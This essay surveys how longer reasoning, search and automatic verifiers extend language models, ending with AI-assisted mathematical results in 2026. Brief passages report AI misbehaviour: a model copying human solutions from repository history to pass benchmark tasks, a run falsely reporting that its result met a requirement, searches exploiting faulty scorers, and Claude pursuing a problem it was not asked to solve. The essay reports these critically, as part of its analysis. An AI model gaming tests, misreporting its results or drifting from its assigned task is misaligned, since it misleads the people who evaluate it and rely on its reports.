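The simplest form is a longer chain of reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps and builds on them. Nothing outside the model checks the chain, so the model has to detect its own mistakes, and any it misses can carry through to the answer.

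Making many independent attempts reduces this risk, because each one starts afresh. A verifier can then pick out a correct answer if any attempt produced one. Without a verifier, developers usually take the most common answer or the one that a reward model scores highest.

Tree search chooses among solutions before they are finished. It extends a partial solution in several ways, evaluates the results and uses most of its remaining computation on the promising ones. This requires a way to score unfinished work, such as AlphaGo's value network. A partial proof or research project is much harder to score than an unfinished game of Go.

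Developers can also run several attempts in parallel and have a model compare and merge them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents", which are copies of it or other models working on parts of a task. A merged answer can combine a good beginning from one attempt with a good ending from another. But the merging model has to recognise the good parts, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

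### Why checking steps matters more than trying more often

Suppose a problem needs an idea that a model has once in 10,000 attempts. The number of attempts n that gives even odds of finding it satisfies

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 1/2, so n ≈ 0.693 / 0.0001 ≈ 6,900

That is feasible for many problems. If the solution needs two such ideas in a row, and a verifier can check only the finished solution, each attempt has a 1 in 100 million chance of success. The model then needs about 69 million attempts for an even chance of solving the problem.

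If the verifier can also check the first idea, the model can keep that idea as soon as it appears and look for the second one from there. This takes 10,000 attempts on average for each idea, or 20,000 in total, compared with an average of 100 million when only the end can be checked. For m ideas, each with probability p, the averages are

checking only the end: 1 / p^m

checking each step: m / p

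If the only check comes at the end, one more idea of this kind would take 10,000 times more computing power, so 1,000 times more isn't enough. But 1,000 times more is enough for 1,000 times as many ideas if there is a check at each step.

The check on the first idea doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it also accepts one wrong idea in 1,000. In 10,000 attempts, it will pass about ten wrong ideas along with the right one. Following up all 11 with 10,000 attempts each brings the total to about 120,000 attempts. If the final check is reliable, that gives nearly even odds of a full solution.

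A model searching for a solution has to recognise progress. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but most valid steps don't help complete the proof. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that drawing more samples makes a useful step more likely to appear but no easier to recognise. Recognising one requires other information, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof, and a verifier that examines only finished outputs may not provide it.

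### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

The clearest measurement of what search adds comes from Go. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network at 3,055 without search, when it always played the move it gave the highest probability, and at 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. With that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. If these ratings are comparable to human ratings, search took the program from well below the best human players to far above them.

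The search evaluated every new position it reached instead of waiting for the end of the game, so it had the kind of step-by-step check that works better according to the arithmetic. It also knew the exact rules, and the network guiding it had learned from self-play. So we can't infer from this result how much search would add to a network that had only imitated people.

AlphaGo Zero retained the gains from search by training its network on the moves that search chose during self-play. The network could then find some moves immediately that had previously required a search, so the next round of search started from a stronger policy and could find better moves.

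The same arithmetic shows why this loop is so powerful. If distillation raises the chance of each rare idea from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a solution that needs two of them takes about 6,900 attempts for a 50% chance of success, instead of 69 million. This holds even when only the finished solution is checked.

The loop also needs a way to correct its mistakes. In Go, if the search overrated a position, the program would lose games from it and the network would learn to rate it lower. RL with verifiable rewards is a cruder version of the same loop. It replaces the tree search with a handful of independent attempts, and the game's result with a verifier.

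Talwar and colleagues tried something similar with no outside correction. They trained models towards the whole answers to which the models already assigned the highest probability. This worked better than lowering the temperature, but only when the model was already fairly good at the task, and the gains were noisy. A little of this training raised pass@k, so it brought out some ability that ordinary sampling had missed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that when models also supply their own tasks and rewards, the parts of the system can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stagnates or declines.

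### What more effort buys language models

Many language models now have an effort setting, which changes how much computation they use without changing their weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five settings. From the lowest to the highest, the model generated 11 times as many tokens, and its score on the company's index rose from 58 to 66. That rise is twice the four-point gap between Fable 5.1 and the previous model, Fable 5, when both ran at maximum effort. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added only one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

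The effect can be larger on long professional assignments. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5's best effort setting scored 407 Elo points above its worst on this kind of work, while using about eight times as many tokens. A gap of that size means the best setting would beat the worst in about 91% of comparisons.

*GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks combine several mental skills, also shows that more reasoning effort can help a lot, but only up to a point. Going from low to high effort improved several models by about 0.6 to 0.9 logits, roughly the difference between two leading models. A gain of 0.9 logits raises a 50% chance of answering a question correctly to about 71%. But for GPT-5.4 Pro, going from high to extra-high effort added just 0.012 logits, well within the margin of error. Going from medium to high effort helped about twice as much with logical reasoning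 as with knowledge of the world, presumably because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

Reasoning for longer can even lower a model's score. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), two open models with 32 billion weights did best on AIME problems with a budget of 12,000 tokens and did worse with larger budgets. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores on its puzzles and games typically level off as reasoning time rises.

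How much a model gains also depends on how good it already is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that extra computation helps most when a model is moderately good at a task. With 100 attempts and a perfect verifier, a success rate of 2% rises to 87%, but a rate of one in a million rises to only 0.01%, and a rate of 95% has little room to rise. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), using 15 to 20 times more computation raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on easy tasks (from 94.4%), 8.5 points on medium tasks (from 53.0%), and 9.0 points on hard tasks, which the model could already solve 8.4% of the time.

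A stronger policy also needs less search to reach the same level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding tests at roughly half the cost per task. However, Artificial Analysis found that at maximum effort Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens.

### What the effort curves leave out

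A rising score doesn't always mean that the extra reasoning solved the problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the model must discover. In the standard setup, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, higher than at low effort, so more effort didn't always help.

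When a different setup preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, every setting scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The extra effort in the standard setup had probably been making up for lost reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* also attributes a large improvement to the test setup, with no change of model.

More effort can also lead a model to look up answers that people have already written, and a score that depends on finding those answers isn't evidence that search takes a model beyond people. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings on eight models. In one of its tests, SWE-Bench Pro, models repair real software, and the original files included a history that contained the human programmers' solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high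 effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

Sun and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed at higher effort on tasks they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, losing eight and gaining five. But the researchers ran each task only once per setting. In repeated runs on another test, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce, so the Terminal-Bench result is weak evidence that more effort hurts performance.

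### Choosing an answer without a verifier

Without a verifier, extra attempts may not improve a model's final answer and can make it worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer on 30% of attempts, the same wrong answer on 40%, and various other wrong answers on the rest. A majority vote over 100 attempts is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 is almost never right, even though the right answer is almost certain to be among the attempts. With enough attempts, a vote can do no better than the model's most common answer, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls the "modal ceiling".

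*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap in practice. On a set of hard problems, going from eight attempts to 16 raised the share of the problems with at least one correct answer from 60.3% to 68.9%. But the selection method, which used a trained verifier, returned the correct answer for about 38% of them with either number of attempts. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that voting weighted by reward can also keep failing however many attempts the model makes, even when the reward scores are accurate.

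An automatic test that sometimes passes wrong answers creates another limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes earlier research on this problem in programming. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is right, and the test passes every right answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000. About ten wrong answers will then pass for each right one, so an answer that passes is right only about 9% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. In the earlier example, a check this poor was still useful for the first idea because a reliable check came at the end.

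Models can check their own work, but these checks cannot replace an independent test. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 did more checking on Terminal-Bench at a high effort setting than at a low one, both on tasks it passed at both settings and on tasks it failed at both. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the test's verifier rejected the result. The low-effort run passed. For every model and test, starting at the lowest setting and moving up only after an outside check found a failure worked at least as well as always using maximum effort.

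These results suggest another way a human limit could remain. When people or a reward model trained on their judgments choose the answer, search will return a better one than those people would have written only if whichever is choosing prefers it. Silver and Sutton see the same kind of ceiling on RL from human feedback. This ceiling is higher than the limit on imitation, but it still depends on what people can judge.

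### A person with more time, or a way past people

Some of this evidence supports the view that longer reasoning helps a model the way extra time helps a person. The model learned most of its steps from people, and more computation lets it take more of those steps and correct more slips. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and concluded that more computation can't solve a problem beyond a model's "fundamental deductive horizon". But each model made only one attempt at each problem, and the problems had known answers, so the levelling off in accuracy doesn't show what the same models could do with thousands of attempts and a check at each step.

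ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* similarly argued that no amount of extra computation would have given GPT-4 the results of o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length. That limits what search can do for one model, but it doesn't cap AI at human level, because developers can train the next model on what the search found.

The comparison with a person is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a mathematician might try a few dozen approaches to a problem in a year, while a model could try the 20,000 from the earlier example in much less time. Some of those could combine familiar steps in new ways, and the results could go beyond what the best expert can do and what humans have recorded so far. The disagreement is therefore about the highest meaning of "human level", which is what humanity could find out with more time.

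Search can choose steps that an imitator would rarely take, as AlphaGo's search did with move 37, although it relied partly on a value network trained by self-play. The evidence for language models is weaker. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra made up a compact algebraic notation for its notes on the games, and that at maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. But people also invent shorthand, and the median member of the public is a much lower standard than the best expert.

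An experiment on open problems with a reliable verifier could help show how far longer reasoning and search carry a model. Researchers would keep the model's weights fixed, give it no access to human-written solutions, and repeatedly increase its computation tenfold. For each problem it solved, they would identify the decisive step, measure how likely the model had been to write that step in a single attempt, and ask specialists whether they recognised the method. They would then distil the successful searches into the model and repeat the process.

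If each round stopped at about the same problems and the solutions used only familiar methods, that would suggest long reasoning does what a person could do with more time. If later rounds kept solving problems that earlier ones couldn't, with methods that specialists found increasingly strange, that would suggest search can take a model beyond human ability. Even then, people might eventually have found the same methods, so the experiment would have to run well past the point where specialists could still explain how people might have found them.

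## Language models searching with an automatic verifier

In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch found a mathematical object larger than any of its kind that people had found. In FunSearch, a language model trained on human text and code writes many short programs, and a scorer determines which ones to build on. The model's weights stayed fixed, so FunSearch shows how far a model trained to imitate people can get when something else selects among its attempts.

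### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The problem starts from all the points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points are in line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these points with no three in line, and the problem is to find the largest one. With two coordinates there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Nobody knows the exact answer for more than six coordinates.

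The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It builds a cap set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. A separate scorer runs the program and counts the points. FunSearch only had to find the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point the same priority.

In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring short ones with high scores. It puts them in a prompt, the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, followed by an empty version 2. Codey, a Google coding model, fills in version 2. A good predictor of text should predict that the third item in an improving series will be better still, so the prompt uses imitation. The scorer then runs the new function, and FunSearch stores it if it works. Several populations of programs develop separately, and every four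 hours FunSearch replaces the worse half of the populations with copies of good programs from the others, so that one mediocre early idea can't dominate the search.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The results in the paper took about a million samples from the model, and only four of 140 runs found the 512-point set.

FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow. This growth rate is the number that c(n)^(1/n) approaches as n increases, where c(n) is the number of points in the largest cap set with n coordinates. FunSearch raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore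 came after people had understood what the program was doing. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch changed one function of up to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025), changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Its scorer can run for hours, and its prompts can include research papers and the results of earlier attempts. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve also performs better with a stronger language model.

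AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found one of the same general kind that took fewer and worked for ordinary numbers.

AlphaEvolve searched for this method indirectly, by improving a standard numerical program that searches for such methods. A program's score was the smallest number of multiplications it reached, together with how often it reached that number from different random starts. The winning version took 15 successive changes. Some added random noise to help the program explore, and another pulled its values towards whole numbers and half-integers, so that rounding them at the end gave an exact method.

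Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the result matters much. The method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones, and each complex multiplication takes three real ones, so multiplying two real matrices could take up to 144 real multiplications. When the method is applied repeatedly to large n-by-n matrices, the number of steps grows as n^2.79, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's method and n^2.37 for the best theoretical methods. People had not found this result before, but it was not a large advance.

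Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Davis complained that the researchers had described only the problems on which it succeeded, and had not disclosed how much human work or how many failed attempts the results required.

A later study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), reported failures as well as successes. The team, which included the leading mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. For some of the problems, the best known answer was already the best possible, so AlphaEvolve could at most match it.

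In one of their experiments, a small hint led to much better results. The task was to find a small set of points with a certain property in a finite plane of q² points, where q is a square. Without help, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large, but they didn't tell it how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out on the order of q^(3/2) points, and it eventually matched the known result.

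Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding things "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. By this account, AlphaEvolve finds results that are missing from the human record but that people could find with more time.

### AlphaProof and training on one hard problem

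FunSearch was not suited to proving theorems because it needs a score that shows which of two imperfect attempts is better, and a proof checker only accepts or rejects each attempt. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learns to estimate its own progress instead.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. At each point in a proof, Lean displays what remains to be proved, and AlphaProof proposes the next step. Its network first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

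RL came next, and it needed far more problems than people had translated into Lean. A language model turned about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations could be wrong without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement. AlphaProof lost one point for every step it took, so its network learned to estimate how many steps remained. A tree search used this estimate to choose which unfinished proofs to continue.

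After training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulated steps of search per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. This improvement is harder to explain as elicitation than the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models caught up with the trained models when given more attempts.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning after it has seen the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on them by RL. It can learn from proving the easier variants when it cannot yet prove the original.

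| Computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from searching for longer alone.

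At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of the three took AlphaProof two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, which is a silver-medal score and one point short of gold.

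### The successors of 2026

In May 2026, DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaProof Nexus. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that may still contain marked gaps. Copies of a Gemini model revise the sketches and can hand individual gaps to AlphaProof. The checker only accepts or rejects a proof, but a sketch with some gaps filled preserves partial progress. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

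Most of this machinery turned out to be unnecessary. *Eureka* (2026) notes that a model solved the same nine problems with a basic loop, writing Lean and revising it after reading the checker's response. This cost more on the hardest problems. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) then built a more efficient version of this loop. After every edit, the model sees Lean's error messages and what remains to be proved. If the checker rejects a finished attempt, the model summarises what it has established and what went wrong, then continues. One successful attempt included 1,123 of these summaries.

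This loop did better than the full AlphaProof Nexus system on five open Erdős problems, using the same language model at lower cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO and settled eight of 236 statements listed as open. An open model in the same loop matched AlphaProof's 50 successes on a set of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, for less than 30 cents per problem.

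These results are harder to interpret as evidence about the imitation ceiling than FunSearch's are. Developers have now put leading models through a great deal of RL, much of it with verifiers. That training taught the models to reason, which is partly why Moalla and colleagues can do without special training for Lean.

### Where the novelty comes from

Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that Codey made little use of information about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, working programs, most of which improved only marginally on existing ones, with an occasional interesting idea. A random change to a program usually breaks it. A model trained on a great deal of human code proposes changes that a programmer might make, so a useful share of them run and a few help.

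The scorer then keeps the few changes that help, and the next round starts from those. Many of AlphaEvolve's 15 changes to the matrix program, such as adding noise, are tricks familiar to engineers who train neural networks. The model would almost never have written all 15 at once, but because the scorer checked each change, the model only had to come up with them one at a time.

This limits what follows from premise 2 of the argument for a ceiling. Imitation restricts each change to something a person might write next, but it doesn't restrict where a long series of changes ends up. After enough rounds, the model is making ordinary edits to a program that no person would have written.

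The results can still stay close to human ideas. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, it found a set almost the same as one in a published paper they had not given it. Such a search also gets stuck when progress requires a change that the model would almost never suggest. Training can help by changing what the model suggests, as it did in AlphaProof.

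People also find it harder to learn from the newer systems' programs. FunSearch's programs were short enough for researchers to spot a symmetry in them. AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Georgiev and colleagues say these programs are not easy to interpret, although people can still study the solution itself.

### Training, search and checking afterwards

A verifier can do three jobs, each with different consequences for the ceiling. When used in training, it changes the model's weights. AlphaProof can apply what it learned from 80 million statements to new problems, so a verifier used this way can raise the model's own ability.

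In FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the loop built by Moalla and colleagues, the verifier guides a search while the model's weights stay fixed. The search can produce a record-breaking result, but the model is no better at the next problem unless developers train it on what the search found.

Sometimes a verifier is used only after the model has finished. An agent called Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case of Erdős problem 1051 in ordinary mathematical prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes how another system later turned the published paper into a Lean proof. Since this check played no part in the discovery, the new idea had to come from the model and its own reasoning. A proof found without a verifier is better evidence of what a model can do by itself than one found through thousands of checked attempts, although a verifier may have helped to train the model.

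Checking afterwards matters most for oversight because it lets people trust that a theorem is true even if they can't follow its proof. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system's researchers suggest using formal checks to decide which proofs people should read.

### Someone has to write the scorer

A search improves whatever the scorer measures. For most of the 67 problems, writing the scorer and the rest of the setup took at most a few hours, but getting them right can take much longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues also got much better results when the person writing the instructions was an expert on the problem. AlphaEvolve can't work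 on tasks that need experiments by hand, which rules out a large part of science.

Searches also exploit faults in the scorer, which Georgiev and colleagues call the "cheating phenomenon". Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the scorer tests it at only 1,000 points. A function that drops below zero between those points passes, and may score higher than any valid solution. If the model produces such a function once in 100,000 attempts, a search of a million attempts will find about ten, and the system will build on them because they score well. A longer search is therefore more likely to find a fault. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* argues that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence, for example when they are based on a model's own confidence instead of the result of running a program.

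It is much harder to get an invalid proof past Lean, but Lean can't check whether the statement proved is the one people meant. Moalla and colleagues' system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem proved in 2003, because someone had left out a condition when writing it in Lean. Finding such errors is useful, and maintainers have since corrected most of those the system found. A misstated theorem that is easy to prove would be more troublesome, because people are less likely to look for an error when a proof succeeds. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a related difficulty. GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument and a system called Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof, but the problem's wording was vague, and at first nobody was sure whether the proof established what Erdős intended.

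### Problems with no partial score

The cap set search worked partly because the verifier could score a set of 500 points above one of 496. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders, which made the search faster and more successful. Counting the touching pairs would have given two cylinders that almost touch no more credit than two that were far apart.

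An unfinished proof has no measurable distance from completion, so each system uses a substitute. AlphaProof estimates the number of steps remaining, AlphaProof Nexus keeps sketches with gaps, and the simpler loops rely on the model's own judgement of whether it is getting closer. That judgement has improved enough for the systems to solve some open problems, but AlphaProof Nexus left 344 of its 353 Erdős problems unsolved, and Moalla and colleagues' system left 228 of its 236 statements unsolved. Some of those may need only a longer search. In others, the model may already have written down the crucial idea and abandoned it because Lean's response did not distinguish it from a dead end.

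## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. By December, AI had helped settle some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proofs can't have come from the models' training text, because nobody had found them before.

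### How many problems, and which

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results by AI models and by people relying heavily on them. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 put together, when the most in any one year was four.

Papers probably mention a problem more often if it has a name and a clear statement, so the ranking measures fame more than depth. But it does counter the suspicion that AI only solves questions nobody had bothered with, which is roughly how Georgiev and colleagues described AlphaEvolve's discoveries. Specialists had worked hard on many of these problems. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes OpenAI's summer results reaching a subject that Yuen had spent a couple of years on as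 a graduate student and that had led to some of his proudest work.

The largest single release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 unsolved problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

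### The Unique Games Conjecture

Suppose you want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts think have none. The best known fast method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of separated rival pairs. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is also NP-hard. It implies similar limits for many other problems.

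The conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can find a solution easily by trying each colour for one variable and following the rules from there. According to the conjecture, if there are enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can.

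OpenAI's October release included a proof with a Lean certificate. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs in this area typically use a very redundant code for each candidate solution, so that a test can catch most mistakes by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction, and that she would have expected one of two other codes. She found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it, and she still thinks a more natural proof may exist.

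These were text messages from the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs yet. But few people are better placed to notice if the central idea was borrowed.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places on a map, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Researchers had found slightly faster methods for both, but none that lowered the exponent. The 3SUM and APSP conjectures are that no such method exists. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a draft written two years earlier that describes these conjectures as widely believed, partly because many people had looked for such a method and failed.

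*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm by Claude that refutes the 3SUM and APSP conjectures. It lowers the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n², and n would have to be about 10³⁷⁶ for n^1.9992 to be half of n². The method also has enormous fixed overhead, so nobody will use it in practice. Researchers had treated the two conjectures as evidence that many other problems have no faster methods either, and the result removes much of that evidence.

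Earlier work had shown how to turn both problems into a third one. Take a matrix with N rows and D columns and another with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. Their product has N² entries, but you need only N²/√D of them. The options cost roughly

one needed entry at a time: (N²/√D) × D = N²√D

the whole product at once: N²

Claude's algorithm: N² / D^0.063

The algorithm starts from a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith, which breaks the whole product into smaller and smaller multiplications, like the branches of a tree. Claude's version follows only the branches that lead to needed entries. This pruning would not work well with most known ways of multiplying matrices, but it works here because Coppersmith's method is based on an identity published by Arnold Schönhage in 1981, which lets many entries share most of the branches they need. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried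 similar pruning with other identities, without success.

### The invariant subspace problem

An invariant subspace of a transformation is a flat slice through the origin that the transformation maps into itself. For example, when a ball spins, its axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space that still has lengths and angles. It is the question of whether every linear transformation of Hilbert space that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has an invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. The subspace must also contain its own limit points.

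In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations with no invariant subspace, but in spaces more general than Hilbert space, which need not have angles. In a 2023 preprint, Enflo argued that Hilbert space has no such examples. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an example in Hilbert space that an internal Claude model constructed from linked blocks. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself ran the Lean proof through three separate checking programs, and all three accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert space and not a more general space.

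This proof is easier for people to follow than the October ones were at first. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation of the construction.

### The Riemann hypothesis and local smoothing

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an employee asked Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a full proof.

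OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width. The mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis itself on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

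Between those two results, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the result. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

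### How the models worked

The systems behind these results, which OpenAI and Anthropic describe as internal models, seem to be general language models rather than dedicated provers such as AlphaProof. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all of the October results came from one agent given one prompt. They took an average of "3 hours" each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this as 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The result about zeros above 7/8 was an exception and probably took far more computing. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on a result announced in September.

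Before the 3SUM result, an Anthropic employee had told Claude to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a problem related to 3SUM being hard. Claude instead found a fast way to solve that problem, which nobody had asked it to do. It solved typical cases first and then all cases. The session used 16 million output tokens and no further human input.

Other results involved more human guidance. Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with the models on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, did not credit one solution to AI because its authors could not separate their reasoning from the model's. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 October results, so outsiders can't tell whether the other prompts contained useful hints.

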